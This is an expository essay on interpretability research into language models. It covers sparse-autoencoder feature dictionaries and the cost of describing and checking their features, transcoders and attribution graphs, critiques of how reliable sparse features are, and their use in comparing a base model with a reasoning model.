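Sparse features are easier to name than neurons, but there are many more of them. In 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one of 16 million on GPT-4. Each dictionary covered activations from a single layer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of 30 million features spread over all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights that anyone can download, and provides up to 128,000 features for each of its 48 layers, or about 6 million in total.

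Reading 30 million features at two minutes each would take a million hours, or 500 working years. If each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B had a dictionary of 262,000 features, the model would have 8.4 million features, 18 times its number of neurons. Reading those features would take 140 working years, compared with 7.6 for the neurons.

A model's architecture fixes its number of neurons, but researchers choose how many entries a dictionary has. "Feature Superposition in Neural Networks" distinguishes the dictionary's size from the number of features in the model, which nobody knows. Someone who has described every entry in a dictionary therefore can't tell whether a larger one would have revealed more.

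### Describing millions of features by machine

Language models can write the descriptions cheaply. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million features. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports nearly the same rate for GPT-4o-mini and about $3,000 per million for the larger GPT-4o. Describing 30 million features would cost about $6,000 at the lower rate and $90,000 at the higher one.

Checking the descriptions costs more than writing them. The detection test costs $588 per 100,000 features with Llama 70B, or about $176,000 for 30 million. The older describe-and-simulate test would cost about $66 million if Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted each activation one token at a time. A system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) combines writing and checking by revising each description over four rounds, using new test texts. This costs $0.006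 per feature with GPT-4o-mini, 34 times as much as a single attempt, and less than $0.13 with the most capable models. For 30 million features, that comes to between $180,000 and $3.9 million, which a large AI company could afford.

The descriptions are about as good as human ones. On a sample of 100 features, Llama 70B's descriptions had median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, and human descriptions had 0.75 and 0.74. But a detection score of 0.74 means that the description is wrong about roughly a quarter of the texts, and the test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. Paulo and colleagues report that in ordinary text a feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts. If a description correctly identified all 100 activating contexts in a million and was wrong about only 1% of the rest, it would still produce about 10,000 false positives, so 99% of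 its positive predictions would be wrong.

Relying on top-activating examples causes the same problems for sparse features as for neurons. When Llama 70B was given only a feature's strongest activations, its descriptions were narrower and had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.77 when it was given examples from the whole range. But examples from the whole range sometimes led to descriptions too broad to be useful. The choice of text also affects which features can be described. In a sample of 10 million tokens cut into short passages, 15% of the features in the larger Gemma dictionary were never active, so there were no examples from which to describe them. With longer passages, the figure fell to 5%.

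Some features are easier to understand from their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. To describe such features, they increased the feature's activation and had a language model summarize which next tokens became more likely. Features that were poorly described from their activating texts did slightly better on average with this method.

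### Connecting features into mechanisms

With sparse autoencoders, it is hard to work out how features interact, because the features in one layer affect those in the next through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore explored transcoders, which imitate a whole feed-forward layer instead of rewriting activations at one point. A transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output:

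T(x) = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ FF(x)

FF(x) is the output of the original layer. The sparse features replace the neurons, so a researcher can calculate one feature's influence on another directly from their weights.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward layers. They replace these layers with the transcoder and draw an attribution graph for a chosen prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

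A = a × w

where a is the activation of s on this prompt and w is the weight between them. If one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2, they contribute 1 and −0.6. Feature t then receives 0.4.

Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step route in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

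Another graph showed that the model can choose a rhyme in advance. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line of a couplet, and altering them changed how the line ended. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

### One prompt and all prompts

An attribution graph explains the model's computation on a single prompt, even though its features come from a dictionary for the whole model. The graph omits features that are inactive on that prompt, and the strength of each connection depends on the activations. The weights also depend on the prompt, because the method keeps the attention pattern from that prompt fixed. This pattern determines which tokens exchange information, and the graph does not explain how the model computed it.

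Ameisen and colleagues also examined weights that apply to all prompts, which would be closer to a whole-model explanation. These weights helped them explain how a model adds small numbers, but were generally harder to interpret than single graphs because many link features in ways that do not matter in practice. A dictionary of 30 million features also has about 450 trillion pairs, too many for anyone to inspect.

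To test how much the graphs capture, Ameisen and colleagues first ran a small 18-layer model with all its feed-forward layers replaced by the transcoder's 10 million features. The modified model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They restricted the test to tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

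For a single prompt, researchers add error nodes that make up the difference between the transcoder and the original layers. The output then matches exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and cuts the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Reading 300 nodes at two minutes each would take ten hours for one prompt.

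Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement may also reach the right answer by a different route than the original model, so experiments like the one with California are essential. A cross-layer feature can pass a result straight to a late layer when the original model computes it in several steps, and the penalty on active features rewards such shortcuts.

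### The dispute over sparse features

The simplest criticism is that the reconstructions are incomplete. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two of Google's autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 2B leave 19% and 23% of the activation variance unexplained. The missing variance may have little effect on the model's output. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), several autoencoders for one layer of Qwen3-8B recovered about 98% of the performance that the model would lose without that layer's information. But errors can accumulate when reconstructions replace many layers at once, as the 50% match for the 18-layer model suggests.

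It is also unclear whether these are the features the model uses. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B but from different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. High scores do not guarantee reproducible features, a point made in the subtitle of "Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders". In that paper, cutting the data budget from 500 million to 5 million lowered the share of performance recovered only from 0.989 to 0.984, and the score for descriptions from 0.866 to 0.852.

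The features also change with the size of the dictionary. A single feature for legal text might split into separate features for contracts and court rulings in a larger dictionary. *FADE* (2025) suggests that larger autoencoders may spread concepts more finely. In a related fault called absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. If the direction for "lion" includes the part for "animal", the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by leaving "animal" inactive whenever a lion appears. The description "animals" would then fit the examples but fail on lions. He and colleagues suspect that splitting and absorption explain why, on the outputs of attention layers, dictionaries of 65,000 features recovered a model's performance less consistently than dictionaries of 16,000.

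In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover known features. They created artificial activation vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. This is a serious problem for finding a rare, unexpected behaviour. The artificial features were unrelated to one another, however, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real models.

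Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while restricting what the autoencoders could learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version did nearly as well as a normal autoencoder, scoring 0.88 instead of 0.90 for descriptions and explaining 0.79 instead of 0.85 of the variance. It did as well or better in a test of editing single facts, such as changing a city's country without changing its language.

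These directions are not entirely random, and the restricted autoencoders could still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point, while two random directions in that layer of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the directions were fully frozen, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score dropped from about 0.73 to about 0.60. The frozen version matched the normal one only in a test of recognizing concepts such as sentiment from a single feature, where both scored 0.70. The experiments show that the usual scores are weak evidence of meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

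Sparse features have often given disappointing results on practical tasks, which test them more directly. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which sparse features generalized poorly or did worse than other methods. In one, a team at Google DeepMind found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes that used sparse features. Sparse features can also be used to steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations. In Wang, Jiang and colleagues' *DLM-Scope* (2026), steering made Qwen-2.5-7B write more about the chosen concept, but its text became 19% to 43% less predictable, a sign of lower fluency. Steering worked better in the last layers of language models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

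### Where the features have helped

Linear probes need labelled examples of a known concept, and they do well when such examples exist. A dictionary might be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues (2025) make this point in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had expected the model to improvise a rhyme but found that it chose one in advance.

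Hu and colleagues narrowed the search by studying only what changed when a mathematical language model learned to reason at length. They kept the original feed-forward layers and trained transcoders to supply the difference between those layers and the reasoning model's. The transcoders had 229,000 features, with at most about ten active per layer on a typical token. Depending on how many features were active, the combined model chose the same next token as the reasoning model 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 61% for the original model.

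Only about 8% of these features seemed directly related to reasoning. Many more concerned mathematics, science or code, or looked like ordinary language features. Hu and colleagues then traced the production of words such as "wait" to 5,600 features. Removing them shortened the combined model's answers by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model also shortened its answers but slightly reduced accuracy.

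Explaining the difference between two models takes less work than explaining either model in full, and it is useful to a developer who wants to know what a round of training changed. But it doesn't explain the original model or any changes to the attention layers. Hu and colleagues also had a language model sort a sample of 7,000 features into types, because a person would need nearly four working years to read even this smaller dictionary.
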